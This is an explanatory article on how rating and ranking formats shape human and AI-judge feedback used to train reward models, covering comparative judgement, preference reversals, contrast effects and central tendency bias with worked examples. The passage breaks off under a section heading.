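# Rating versus ranking: how the format of a question changes human judgement and feedback on AI outputs

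## Rating and ranking as ways of asking for a judgement

A rating, also called a score or absolute feedback, gives one item a value on a scale, such as 1 to 7 or thumbs up or down. A ranking, also called relative feedback, puts two or more items in order. Both became formal methods in psychology about a century ago. In 1927, Louis L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to use comparisons alone to build a scale for measuring things like the quality of handwriting. In 1932, Rensis Likert introduced the Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". AI developers now use both formats to collect opinions on their models' outputs. The choice of format matters because the same person can judge the same items differently under each.

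Suppose someone asks an AI system why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth, and the system produces four answers. Answer A explains clearly that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth. Answer B gives the same explanation in the middle of a long history of the Moon. Answer C names the phenomenon, tidal locking, in a single line but does not explain it. Answer D relies on the common mistaken belief that the Moon does not rotate. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 7 and later ranks the four without looking back at the scores. The table shows both results beside the true quality of each answer, which is known only because the example is invented.

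| Answer | True quality | Score | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1st |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3rd |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2nd |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4th |

Developers use judgements like these to train AI systems. People, or a language model acting as an AI judge, assess a large number of outputs. The developer uses those assessments to train a reward model, which predicts how good a new output is, and then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for video generators and notes that a generator improves only on the properties its reward model can detect. The assessments can be ratings or rankings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Romanian, Google's Gemini models scored single answers from 0 to 10 under one method and picked the better of two answers under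 another.

### What a score and an order each record

The judge gave A and B the same score, but a strict order would require putting one of them first, even if the judge thought they were equally good. The scores also indicate how good each answer is. A score of 5 is above the midpoint of the scale, so a developer might treat it as good enough to show to a user. The order doesn't include this information, since the judge could have given the same order if all four answers had been excellent or all four wrong. Finally, the scores show the distance between answers, with C one point below B and D one point below C.

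Researchers disagree about whether those distances mean anything. An analyst who averages or subtracts scores assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, and the same size for everybody. *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a review of questionnaires in human-computer interaction research, rejects both assumptions. The step from "fairly" to "extremely" may be larger than the step from "moderately" to "fairly", and two people who find a device equally easy to use may tick different boxes. On this view, an analyst should use only the order of each person's ratings. Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*, reach a similar position from economics. An analyst can predict a choice by knowing only which option a person prefers, and a gap of ten points may mean a large difference to one patient and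 a small one to another.

The case against treating scores as numbers is stronger in principle than in practice. *Ratings are Overrated!* itself mentions a 2010 test in which the ordinary correlation coefficient, which treats ratings as numbers, performed well compared with one that uses only ranks. The test used a single dataset, but it suggests that the error may often be small.

Purely relative judgements also have a drawback, since they order items without showing how good any of them is. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, 50 in each of three categories. The experts compared paintings only within a category, so their comparisons could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. To put all the paintings on a common scale, the researchers took those whose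 ratings the experts closely agreed on and used them as fixed points for the rest. Similarly, a developer can use a ranking to choose which of four answers to show, but needs other information to decide whether any of them is fit to show.

### Full rankings, pairs and best-worst choices

Both formats come in several versions. The shortest rating scale has two points, thumbs up and thumbs down. The judge using it would probably give A, B and C a thumbs up, so the ratings would not show any differences among them.

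In a full ranking, the judge orders the whole set. Ranking four answers settles all six possible pairs at once. Long lists are harder to rank. Mühlbacher and colleagues note that people usually find it easy to place the top and bottom items, but that their ordering of the middle is unreliable.

A pairwise comparison is the smallest ranking, in which a judge picks the better of two items. Each comparison is simple, but the number of pairs grows quickly, since n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers form 6 pairs, and fifty paintings form 1,225. Zhao and colleagues had their experts compare 612 pairs in each category, about half. Judges can skip pairs because their other choices give indirect evidence about the missing ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers A to B and C to D, and then B to C. The last choice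 is also evidence that A is better than D, although the judge never compared those two. Thurstone's method allowed no "equal" answers, but the painting experts could declare a draw.

Best-worst choice falls between a paired comparison and a full ranking. The judge sees a small group, typically four items, and names only the best and the worst. Naming A best and D worst settles five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C open. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) put each item into several different groups. An item's score was the share of times judges chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. These scores run from −1 to 1 and look like ratings, but they come entirely from relative judgements.

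### Latent quality and noise

The "true quality" in the table is what statisticians call latent quality, the unobserved value that a judgement is meant to measure. Actual judgements scatter around it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, express this in two short formulas, where w stands for latent quality:

- Score of A = w(A) + noise
- The judge picks A over B if w(A) − w(B) + noise is greater than zero

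The noise is a random amount, zero on average, that changes with every judgement. It may differ in size between the two formulas. A comparison depends only on the difference in quality between two answers. Adding one point to the quality of every answer would therefore not change any comparison, so a ranking can't show how good the answers are in absolute terms.

Ratings can be very noisy even when they all come from one person. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate how positive 180 words and phrases were on a scale from −4 to 4, then rate them again a few minutes to a few days later. Workers changed their rating in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

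Besides this noise, ratings contain errors from miscalibration, which means that judges map the same quality to different numbers. Some judges also show leniency, which means that they score everything too high. The judge in the example shows close-to-average bias, the tendency to give scores nearer the average than the items deserve. A's score is too low and D's is too high, but the judge is not lenient, because the four scores average 4.25, as the true qualities do.

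Thurstone used inconsistency in people's judgements to estimate how far apart items are. If A is only slightly better than B, people will sometimes pick B, and the more often they do, the closer the two items are. In the simplest version of his law, the distance between two items is 1.41 times x, where x is the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to the share of judgements in favour of A. If A wins 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and the items are one unit apart. (One unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuation in a judge's impression of a single item.) We can therefore estimate distances from many noisy comparisons of the same items, but not from a single ranking. The method needs some disagreement, because if everyone prefers A to D, we can tell that the gap is wide but not how wide. The Bradley-Terry model, now common in AI training, uses the same idea with a slightly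 different curve.

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, orders derived from people's scores typically contained more errors than orders that people gave directly. One argument for collecting scores anyway is that anyone can turn a set of scores into an order, but nobody can turn a single order into scores. The formal version relies on a theorem of information theory, which states that no manipulation of data can add information to them. Shah and colleagues reject this argument. It would hold if people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads and checking which number was higher, but the experiments suggest that people do something else.

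### What "accuracy" means

Which format did better on the four answers? That depends on the measure.

One measure is the average error in the scores, and scoring does much better than ranking on it. The judge's scores differ from the true qualities by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5 points. The ranking contains no scores, but an analyst could assign them by spreading the four places evenly over the scale, as 7, 5, 3 and 1. The average error would then be 1.25 points.

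Another measure is the share of pairs in the right order. The ranking reverses B and C but gets the other five pairs right, for 83%. The scores also get five pairs right, but they tie A and B. Shah and colleagues count a tie as half an error, which would give the scores 92%. Counting ties as wrong gives 83%, the same as the ranking, and leaving them out gives 100%. Published comparisons have this problem too. Li and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer a normal video to a copy with its segments shuffled. One model, VideoScore v1, was right on 49.5% of pairs with ties counted as wrong, and on 55.6% of the pairs where it preferred one video. Guessing gives 50%, so the model looks worse or better than chance depending on how ties are treated.

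Often the only thing that matters is picking the best item. Here the ranking does better, because it puts A first, while someone using the scores would have to choose at random between A and B. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, uses this type of measure for most of its questions. The model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Such a measure treats all wrong picks alike. For most practical decisions, Goldberger and Rudi prefer to measure the expected loss in quality, so that picking B instead of A loses one point and picking D loses four.

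In real data too, scores can order items well without giving each item's value precisely. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored from 1 to 5 how well captions fitted their images. Their average ratings put the captions in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.908 (1 means identical orders), but differed from the reference scores by about half a point on average. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) contains a similar finding for AI judges that assess answers about images. On tasks with charts, infographics and visual mathematics, the judges' scores followed the human order fairly well, but the range of possible human scores for any given answer remained wide.

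All of this assumes that someone knows the true quality. Nobody does for matters of taste or tone, so researchers tend to measure agreement instead. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, for instance, split their judgements at random into two halves, computed scores from each half, and checked how closely the two sets of scores matched. High agreement rules out a lot of noise, but not a bias that all the judges share.

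### Cognitive load

The formats also differ in how hard they are to use. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited mental resources. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, a review of ways to measure it, distinguishes this demand from the effort the person puts in. The distinction matters for feedback work because a bored judge who gives every answer a 4 makes very little effort, even though scoring is no easier.

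*Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* sorts measures of load into subjective and objective. Subjective measures ask people how difficult a task was. Objective ones include the time taken, physical signs such as pupil size, and performance on a second task. For example, the judge might have to press a key at every tone while comparing answers, and slower presses would indicate that the comparison uses more capacity.

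Ayres, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load*, reviewed 33 experiments in which the same people solved tasks of varying complexity. Most of the physical measures of cognitive load had some validity, but self-reports had the most. According to *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, the most popular measure of load is a single question with nine possible answers, from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort". This complicates comparisons of rating with ranking, because the question is itself a rating, and miscalibration and close-to-average bias can affect it as they affect any other score. Time taken avoids that problem, but a slow judge may be either struggling or careful.

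## Why scores and orders of the same items can disagree

The judge in the Moon example scored answer B higher than answer C but later ranked C above B. Chance could explain this, since people often change their scores when they repeat a task. However, experiments have also found causes that make scores and orders disagree in a predictable direction, and collecting more judgements of the same kind does not remove them.

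### Seeing items together changes which features count

Judges often score items one at a time, but they need to see at least two to put them in order. Psychologists call these conditions separate and joint evaluation. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) found that people can prefer one item in separate evaluation and another in joint evaluation. Hsee asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both, and others saw and priced only one.

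Students who saw only one of two dictionaries offered about $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Students who saw both dictionaries showed a very clear preference for the torn one and offered more for it. The change between the two conditions was too large to put down to chance.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so a student who sees only one dictionary relies mostly on the cover. When the student also sees a dictionary with twice as many entries, 10,000 looks low, and the number starts to affect the price they would pay.

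Hsee tested this idea with two job candidates and two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One candidate had written more programs in the language the job required, and the other had better university grades. One CD changer had less distortion, which means better sound, and the other held more discs. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average salaries and prices that students offered:

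| Item | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer: 10 programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| CD changer: 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $212 | $228 |
| CD changer: 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $256 | $204 |
| CD changer: 5 discs, 0.003% distortion, usual range given | $222 | $222 |
| CD changer: 20 discs, 0.01% distortion, usual range given | $177 | $186 |

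The last two rows are the best evidence for the explanation. Most students had little idea whether 0.003% distortion was good. Hsee told some of them that CD changers on the market range from 0.002% to 0.012%, and the reversal disappeared. These students offered more for the machine with the better sound whether they saw one machine or both.

The reversal also does not appear when both features are equally hard to judge. Hsee asked students to price televisions whose tags gave unexplained numbers for "clarity" and "warranty", and the students leaned towards the same television whether they saw the televisions one at a time or together. When he explained that the warranty number was a length in months, students who saw one television at a time tended to offer more for the one with the longer warranty, while those who saw both still preferred the one with the clearer picture.

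Scores are also less informative when raters lack reference points. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 by the applicant's result on an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the exam, students gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.1 and an applicant with 1,400 points an average of 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible result and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

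All these effects come from how many items the judge sees at once, not from whether the judge gives scores or a ranking. Hsee's students named a price for each item even when they saw two together. A judge who scores four answers on one screen is therefore evaluating them jointly, and the scores should agree more closely with a ranking. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as a continuum, because someone who scores items one after another can still remember the earlier ones.

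### A score depends on the other items in the set

In 1965 the American psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which describes how the other items in a set affect a score. Its formula is

C = wR + (1 − w)F

- C is the score, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.
- R, the range value, is the item's position between the worst and best items in the set: (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality).
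- F, the frequency value, is the share of the other items that are worse than this one.
- w is a weight between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the range counts. (It has nothing to do with the w that stood for latent quality earlier.)

Suppose two batches of answers both range in quality from 2 to 6, and w is 0.5. We multiply C by 6 and add 1 to turn it into a score from 1 to 7.

| Answer | Qualities in its batch | R | F | C | Score |
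|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 4 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 4.5 |
| Quality 5 | 2, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 4.25 |

The worse answer gets the higher score because most of its batch is worse still. A judge who compared the two answers directly would presumably choose the better one. The formula never changes the order within a single batch, since R and F both rise with quality. Scores can give the wrong order when someone compares them across batches, which is hard to avoid when many judges share a large job.

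The range value implies that people will stretch a narrow set over the whole scale. *Nudge and bias in subjective ratings?* (McDougall, Reppa and Taylor, 2022) tested this with computer icons. Across six experiments, 444 participants rated 180 icons from 1 to 7 on one characteristic, such as visual appeal. One group started with 60 icons that were high on that characteristic, another started with 60 that were low on it, and a third saw all 180 in random order. If people spread whatever they see over the whole scale, all three groups should average about 4 on their first 60 icons.

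McDougall and colleagues found substantial bias in ratings of icons' visual appeal and complexity, and in ratings of highly pictorial icons. Participants' ratings changed rapidly and dramatically when they were shown the next 60 icons without any announcement. This bias did not appear in ratings that relied only on learned associations between an icon and its meaning, or in ratings of the emotions an icon conveys. People evidently have a more stable standard for some judgements than for others. A designer who asks people to rate the appearance of only attractive icons may learn which ones they like best, but the scores will not show how attractive the whole set is.

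The item rated just before has a particularly strong influence on a score, which is known as a contrast effect. Interviews for a German study grant provide evidence from real decisions. Each interviewer meets twelve candidates over two days and rates them from 1 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a vote to admit. The organisers assign candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random, so those who follow a strong candidate should be as good as anyone else. Yet in 29,466 interviews, candidates who came directly after someone with a yes vote were about 15% less likely to get a yes. At a consulting company where interviewers usually see three candidates a day, the figure was about 40%.

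These interviewers had no quota to fill, so they were not limiting their yes votes. The previous candidate's quality affected the rating about three times as much as the quality of an average other candidate in the sequence, and more when the two candidates were similar, for example in gender or field of study. The effect survived even though interviewers for the grant could revise their ratings after meeting all twelve candidates. Ordering candidates by their ratings will therefore sometimes place a weaker candidate above a stronger one because of the order in which they were interviewed. Ranking everyone at the end might help, but it probably wouldn't remove the effect completely, since the interviewers didn't correct their ratings when they had the chance.

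### Feelings favour ordering, and reasoning favours scoring

Whether people judge by feeling or by reasoning may matter too. In *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment*, Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015) propose that people who judge by feeling mainly compare items with one another, while those who reason are more inclined to value each item by itself. They suggest that feelings evolved to guide choices such as fight or flight, which require knowing only which option is better. They acknowledge having no direct evidence for this origin, but report six studies of the tendency.

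The researchers first asked 539 people to imagine evaluating six faces, dishes or products on two dimensions, one more emotional than the other. For dishes, these were tastiness and ease of preparation. Participants had to choose which dimension to rank and which to rate. Between 55% and 60% chose to rank on the emotional dimension and rate on the reasoned one, while 28% to 40% chose the opposite. Another 92 people then used both formats to judge six faces. Of those who judged attractiveness, 59.5% thought ranking suited the task better, compared with 36.4% of those who judged intelligence.

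A laboratory study used the smell of fresh baking to engage students' feelings. Ninety-nine students evaluated pictures of pastries, some in a room with the smell and some in a room without it. Among students who ranked the pastries, the smell raised confidence in the judgement from 4.97 to 5.75 on a 7-point scale. Among those who rated them, confidence was 5.32 without the smell and 5.07 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

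Pham and colleagues also looked for signs that people compare items without being told to rank them. They showed 130 students twelve photographs on one screen and had them rate each person from 0 to 100, either as a date or as a partner for a class project. Compared with students rating project partners, those rating dates followed the screen layout less closely in the order they gave their ratings and were slightly more likely to start with their favourites. They also better remembered where their top three had been. When they later had to order their second, third and fourth choices, they placed an average of 2.03 of the three correctly, compared with 1.62 for the other group.

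The remaining two studies tested whether practice with one format carries over to an unrelated judgement. After ranking several sets of pictures, people offered an average of $27 for 5 DVDs and $41 for 10. After rating the pictures, they offered $24 and $45, so the number of DVDs affected their offers more. In the other study, people imagined winning $25 in a lottery where the other possible prize was either $15 or $50. The other prize changed their excitement by 1.75 points on a 7-point scale after practice with ranking, but by 1.3 points after practice with rating.

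All six studies used hypothetical tasks, although Pham and colleagues mention a similar result from a real speed-dating event. The effects in the DVD and lottery studies were small, and several of the main results only just reached statistical significance. None of the six tested whether the rankings were more accurate than the ratings, or whether the two put the items in a different order. The studies make it plausible, but do not show, that a judge relies more on feelings when ranking and more on reasons when scoring. O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, comes closer to a direct test, using prices instead of scores. People tended to offer more money for useful goods but to choose pleasurable ones.

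### Judges use the scale differently

When several judges share the work, miscalibration can put the items in the wrong order. If a generous judge scores one essay and a strict judge scores a better one, the weaker essay may get the higher score. One remedy is to assume that each judge's scores are off by a fixed amount and correct for it, but real judges rarely follow such a simple pattern. John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, experimented with adjusting reviewers' scores and found that it generally did harm.

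Another remedy is to discard the numbers and keep only the order in which each judge placed the items. However, Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can still give better results than the order they imply, even if each judge distorts the scale in an arbitrary way. Many researchers had assumed that only the order could be trusted when the distortions are unknown.

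*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens. Paper P has a true quality of 4 and paper Q has a true quality of 7. Ann would score them 1 and 5, and Ben would score them 6 and 8 (the names are added here). Ann and Ben each read one paper, assigned at random.

- If Ann reads P and Ben reads Q, the scores are 1 and 8. Q is correctly ahead by 7 points.
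- If Ann reads Q and Ben reads P, the scores are 5 and 6. P is wrongly ahead by 1 point.

Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so the orders contain no information and we can only guess. Always choosing the higher score is no better here, since it is right in one case out of two. Wang and Shah instead choose the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap. If the gap is d, one version of their rule uses the probability

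½ × (1 + d / (1 + d))

A gap of 7 gives a probability of 94%, and a gap of 1 gives 75%. The rule therefore picks Q 94% of the time under the first assignment and 25% of the time under the other, for an average of 59%.

The rule always beats guessing because correct gaps are larger than wrong ones. Q's lead is 7 points under one assignment and −1 under the other. These add up to 6, which is the sum of the 4 points by which Ann scores Q above P and the 2 points by which Ben does. Both of those numbers are positive as long as each reviewer gives the better paper a higher score, so the two leads must also have a positive sum. A wrong gap is therefore always smaller than the correct gap under the other assignment.

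The proof requires each judge's score to rise whenever quality does, which rules out ties such as the two 5s in the Moon example, though Wang and Shah extend the result to scores with some random noise. Items must be assigned to judges at random. The rule must also involve chance, because Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The guarantee is also weak, because the results may be only slightly better than 50%. Suppose a generous reviewer would give the two papers 0.8 and 0.9, and a strict one would give them 0.2 and 0.3. The same version of the rule is then right only 52% of the time. Moreover, the proof compares scores with the order those same scores imply, not with an order the judge gives directly. Wang and Shah have in mind careful work such as peer review. They exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings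 and ranking is often faster and easier.

### A large majority does not imply a large difference

Orders can also mislead when people combine them across judges. Suppose two judges each give item A a 5 and item B a 4, while a third gives A a 1 and B a 7. A wins the vote by two to one, but B has the higher average, 5 against 3.7. B's lead depends entirely on the third judge, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether that judge feels more strongly than the others or just uses more of the scale.

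Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau (2025), in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B...*, studied how people interpret such votes. They start with a simple calculation. If people rate two products from 1 to 10 and every combination is equally likely, there are 45 combinations in which A beats B. Nine of them have a gap of 1 point and only one has a gap of 9 points, and the average gap is 3.67. If 90% of people prefer A and 10% prefer B, the expected difference between the average ratings is

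0.9 × 3.67 − 0.1 × 3.67 = 2.93

For a 70% majority, the figure is about 1.5. The average differences in millions of real ratings of jokes, beers and films were very close to those in the simulations.

People often overestimate the difference between two items' average ratings when told what share of raters scored one higher. Overton and colleagues told 86 business students in a data analytics course that 500 people had rated two wines from 1 to 6. Some students learned that 90% had rated wine A higher, and others that 60% had. In both cases, the most likely difference between the average ratings was less than one point, but 93% of students given the 90% figure and 75% of those given the 60% figure guessed a larger difference.

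This mistake affects choices. In another experiment, people chose between a hotel at $125 a night and one at $98. When they saw average ratings of 87 and 75 out of 100, 42% chose the expensive hotel. When they read that 70% of guests had rated the expensive hotel higher, 76% chose it, even though the two descriptions are roughly equivalent by the calculation above.

A person's scores and choices need not conflict. Overton and colleagues had 499 people choose the funnier of two jokes and then rate both. Nobody rated the joke they had rejected higher, and only 14 rated the two equally. However, they had just made their choice and may have wanted to be consistent with it.

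A large majority can still go with a large difference in scores, as when most people love A and hate B. But the share of votes alone isn't enough to work out the size of the difference, even with Thurstone's method. The method turns a 90% majority into a distance of 1.8 units, where the unit is the size of the fluctuation in people's impressions. The same majority therefore corresponds to about 0.9 points on the rating scale if impressions vary by half a point, and about 3.6 points if they vary by two.

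### Which disagreements are errors

Sometimes the scores are plainly wrong. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set contained the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw away the broken ones and still have more. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Contrast effects are also errors if a score is meant to measure the candidate, because a candidate's ability doesn't depend on who was assessed before them.

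Joint evaluation can mislead people too. Students who saw both CD changers without knowing the usual range of distortion offered $24 more for the one with less distortion. At home they would hear only one machine, and the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% is probably too small to notice. They might well be happier with the 20-disc machine, which students valued more when each saw only one.

In other cases neither answer is wrong. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment from 1992 in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split a higher rating. Comparing the settlements draws attention to the extra $100, while rating them separately draws attention to fairness, and a reasonable person can care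 about both. Votes and average ratings can likewise both be correct when they disagree, because votes count how many people prefer an item and average ratings also reflect how much they prefer it.

In the Moon example, we know the ranking was wrong about B and C because the table gives their true qualities. With real answers, a researcher could show the judge both the scores and the ranking and ask which they would keep. A judge who had overlooked something would probably correct the mistake, but one who had weighed accuracy when scoring and brevity when ranking might stand by both.

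## Close-to-average bias and what it does to scores and orders

The judge in the Moon example showed close-to-average bias, giving scores nearer the average than the answers deserved. Researchers more often write about central tendency bias, or centrality, the clustering of scores in the middle of the scale. One way to measure close-to-average bias is to plot scores against true quality and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means an extra point of quality raises the score by one point on average, and a lower slope means the judge has compressed the differences. The slope for the four answers about the Moon is 0.54.

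### The midpoint of the scale and the average of the items

Scores can drift towards the midpoint of the scale, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, or towards the average quality of the items. For the Moon answers, that average is 4.25, which is too close to 4 to show which of the two the scores drifted towards.

When answers are better than the midpoint of the scale, it matters whether a judge's scores drift towards that midpoint or towards the average of the answers. Suppose three answers deserve 5, 6 and 7, the midpoint is 4, and the judge halves each score's distance from the point it drifts towards. Drifting towards the midpoint gives 4.5, 5 and 5.5, while drifting towards the average gives 5.5, 6 and 6.5. Both narrow the spread equally, but drifting towards the midpoint also makes the scores too low overall, which could look like severity.

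Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, reanalysed an experiment that makes it possible to tell the two apart. Online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. Other participants acted as supervisors. Each supervisor saw how a worker had done on one random page and rated the worker from 0 to 100, with the instruction that ratings should reflect the percentage correct over all ten pages. The supervisors also saw a chart of all the workers' results. Workers got 42.5% of the images right on average, well below the scale's midpoint of 50. When ratings did not affect the workers' pay, the line that best fitted them was

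rating = 18.3 + 0.573 × result on the page seen

On this line, the rating equals the page result at about 43. Supervisors tended to rate workers with better pages below their page result and workers with worse pages above it, so their ratings moved towards the workers' average rather than the midpoint of 50. But the supervisors knew that average, and a judge who doesn't know how good the items generally are may well move towards the midpoint instead.

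Some influences push scores apart instead. In range-frequency theory, for example, judges spread their scores for a narrow set of items across the scale. The slope in any real set of scores is the net result of both kinds of influence.

### Why some judges avoid extreme scores

Some people avoid the ends of a scale almost regardless of what they are judging. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that online workers generally hesitated to give a 1 or a 5 on a five-point scale. They gave even more 3s and 4s when rating several criteria at once than when rating one at a time.

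Psychologists call a person's habitual way of using a scale a response style. Sung and Wu (2018), in *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*, describe people who favour the middle categories and others who favour the extremes. The habit seems to carry over from one task to another. Gim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the evaluation capacity of university students*, had 110 students use a 1-to-10 scale to score 30 advertising slogans for instant noodles and 30 drawings of inventions. Students who gave many scores between 4 and 6 to the slogans tended to do the same with the inventions (a correlation of 0.43). In a second study, 64 students used the same criteria for both tasks, and the correlation was about 0.65.

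Judges may also have a social reason to avoid unusual scores. *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007) examined scores from the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003 and found that judges adjusted their scores to reach a target level of agreement with the rest of the panel. Such a judge aims for the score the others will probably give that skater. For a favourite, that score could be close to the top of the scale, so this caution doesn't necessarily produce middling scores. It does make agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy, because the judges may agree only by guessing each other's scores.

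### Why hedging makes sense for an uncertain judge

A judge who is trying to be accurate also has a reason to keep scores near the average. Suppose that the judge's impression x of an item is its true quality plus some noise. The qualities have an average of m and a variance of V (variance is the average squared distance from the average), and the noise has an average of zero and a variance of N. The judge gives the score

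score = m + k(x − m)

where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 1 the judge reports the impression unchanged, and with k = 0 every item gets the average score. The error in the score is

score − quality = k × noise − (1 − k)(quality − m)

If the noise is unrelated to quality, the average squared error is

k²N + (1 − k)²V

A large k lets in a lot of noise, while a small k makes good items look worse and bad items look better than they are. To find the best compromise, we set the derivative with respect to k, 2kN − 2(1 − k)V, to zero. This gives

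k = V / (V + N)

or, in words, quality variance divided by the sum of quality variance and noise variance. If m is 5 and both variances are 4, k is 0.5. An impression of 5 then becomes a score of 5, and an impression of 9 becomes a score of 7. The average squared error falls from 4 to 2.

Excellent items are rare, so an item that seems like a 9 is more likely to be a good one that the rater overestimated than an outstanding one that the rater underestimated.

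Whether these scores are biased depends on how we group the items. Items that deserve a 9 get a 7 on average, which is close-to-average bias. But if we group items by the score they received, those with a 7 also deserve a 7 on average, provided quality and noise both follow bell curves. So the writer of an excellent answer could fairly complain about a score that a reader would have no reason to object to when deciding what to read.

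Hedging that makes sense for one judge can be too much for a group. If a hundred judges each have k = 0.5 and score an item that deserves a 9, their average will be close to 7. Their separate errors largely cancel, leaving little noise to hedge against, but the pull towards 5 remains. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that averaging removes noise but not what the judges have in common. An analyst who knows m and k can stretch the average back to 9.

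### How much people actually hedge

It is usually hard to tell whether people hedge by the right amount, because you have to know how noisy their information is. For the typing experiment, we can calculate the right amount. The workers' overall results had a standard deviation of 15.5 points, a variance of about 240. Luck on a page of ten images produces about the same variance, so k should be near 0.5.

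Rilke and Sliwka estimated the best line directly, by fitting the workers' true results to their page results. They also gave the supervisors' task to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Its ratings lay almost exactly on that line, with a slope of 0.525. The human supervisors' slope was 0.573, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The supervisors' ratings were therefore strongly compressed, but on average no more than the uncertainty justified.

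Individual supervisors were much less sensible than the average suggests. People who saw identical page results gave very different ratings. The page result and whether the worker's pay was at stake together explained only 27% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 99% of the variation in the model's. When pay was not at stake, the model's ratings were also about 9 points closer to the workers' true results than the supervisors' ratings were. So the good average slope may combine people who hedged too much with people who hedged too little. The task also made good hedging unusually easy, because the supervisors knew the average and the spread, and every point on the scale had a definite meaning. Few people who judge essays or chatbot answers have any of these advantages.

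Gim and colleagues offer some evidence from a more subjective task, in which they compared the students' scores for slogans and inventions with the average scores of two experts in each field. Students who used the middle of the scale more were closer to the experts. The correlation between use of middle scores and error was −0.52 in one study and −0.36 in the other. In the second study, the more accurate students typically gave 43% to 50% of their scores in the middle range, and the less accurate ones 27% to 33%.

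This is consistent with sensible hedging, but the comparison favours cautious students. The error measure squares each difference, so a mistaken 9 adds a lot to a student's error. Averaging two experts' scores also removes some extreme scores from the standard. A student could do well on this measure without being especially good at telling which slogan is better.

### How leniency differs

Leniency raises all the scores instead of bringing them closer together, so we can include it in the formula by adding a constant b:

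score = m + k(x − m) + b

Rilke and Sliwka could observe b separately because some supervisors knew that their rating would decide a bonus. The worker received $1 plus 2 cents for each rating point. Supervisors in this group rated workers 9.7 points higher for the same page result, which added about 19 cents to the worker's pay. The slope showed no clear change. The fitted line gives workers with page results of 20 and 80 average ratings of 29.8 and 64.1 without the bonus, and 39.5 and 73.9 with it. GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change when it received the same information about the bonus. Rilke and Sliwka attribute the difference to people's concern for the worker.

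An analyst should also check for leniency before deciding which average the scores are pulled toward. In the bonus group, the rating equals the page result at about 66, which is neither the midpoint of the scale nor the workers' average. It results from adding a constant to the same compressed line.

As long as a judge's leniency, b, is the same for every item, the order doesn't change. The order can be distorted if the judge is more generous to some items than to others, or if scores reach the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge who adds two points to everything gives a 7 to answers that deserve 5, 6 and 7, so leniency also erases differences, but only at the top of the scale.

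### When the order survives compression

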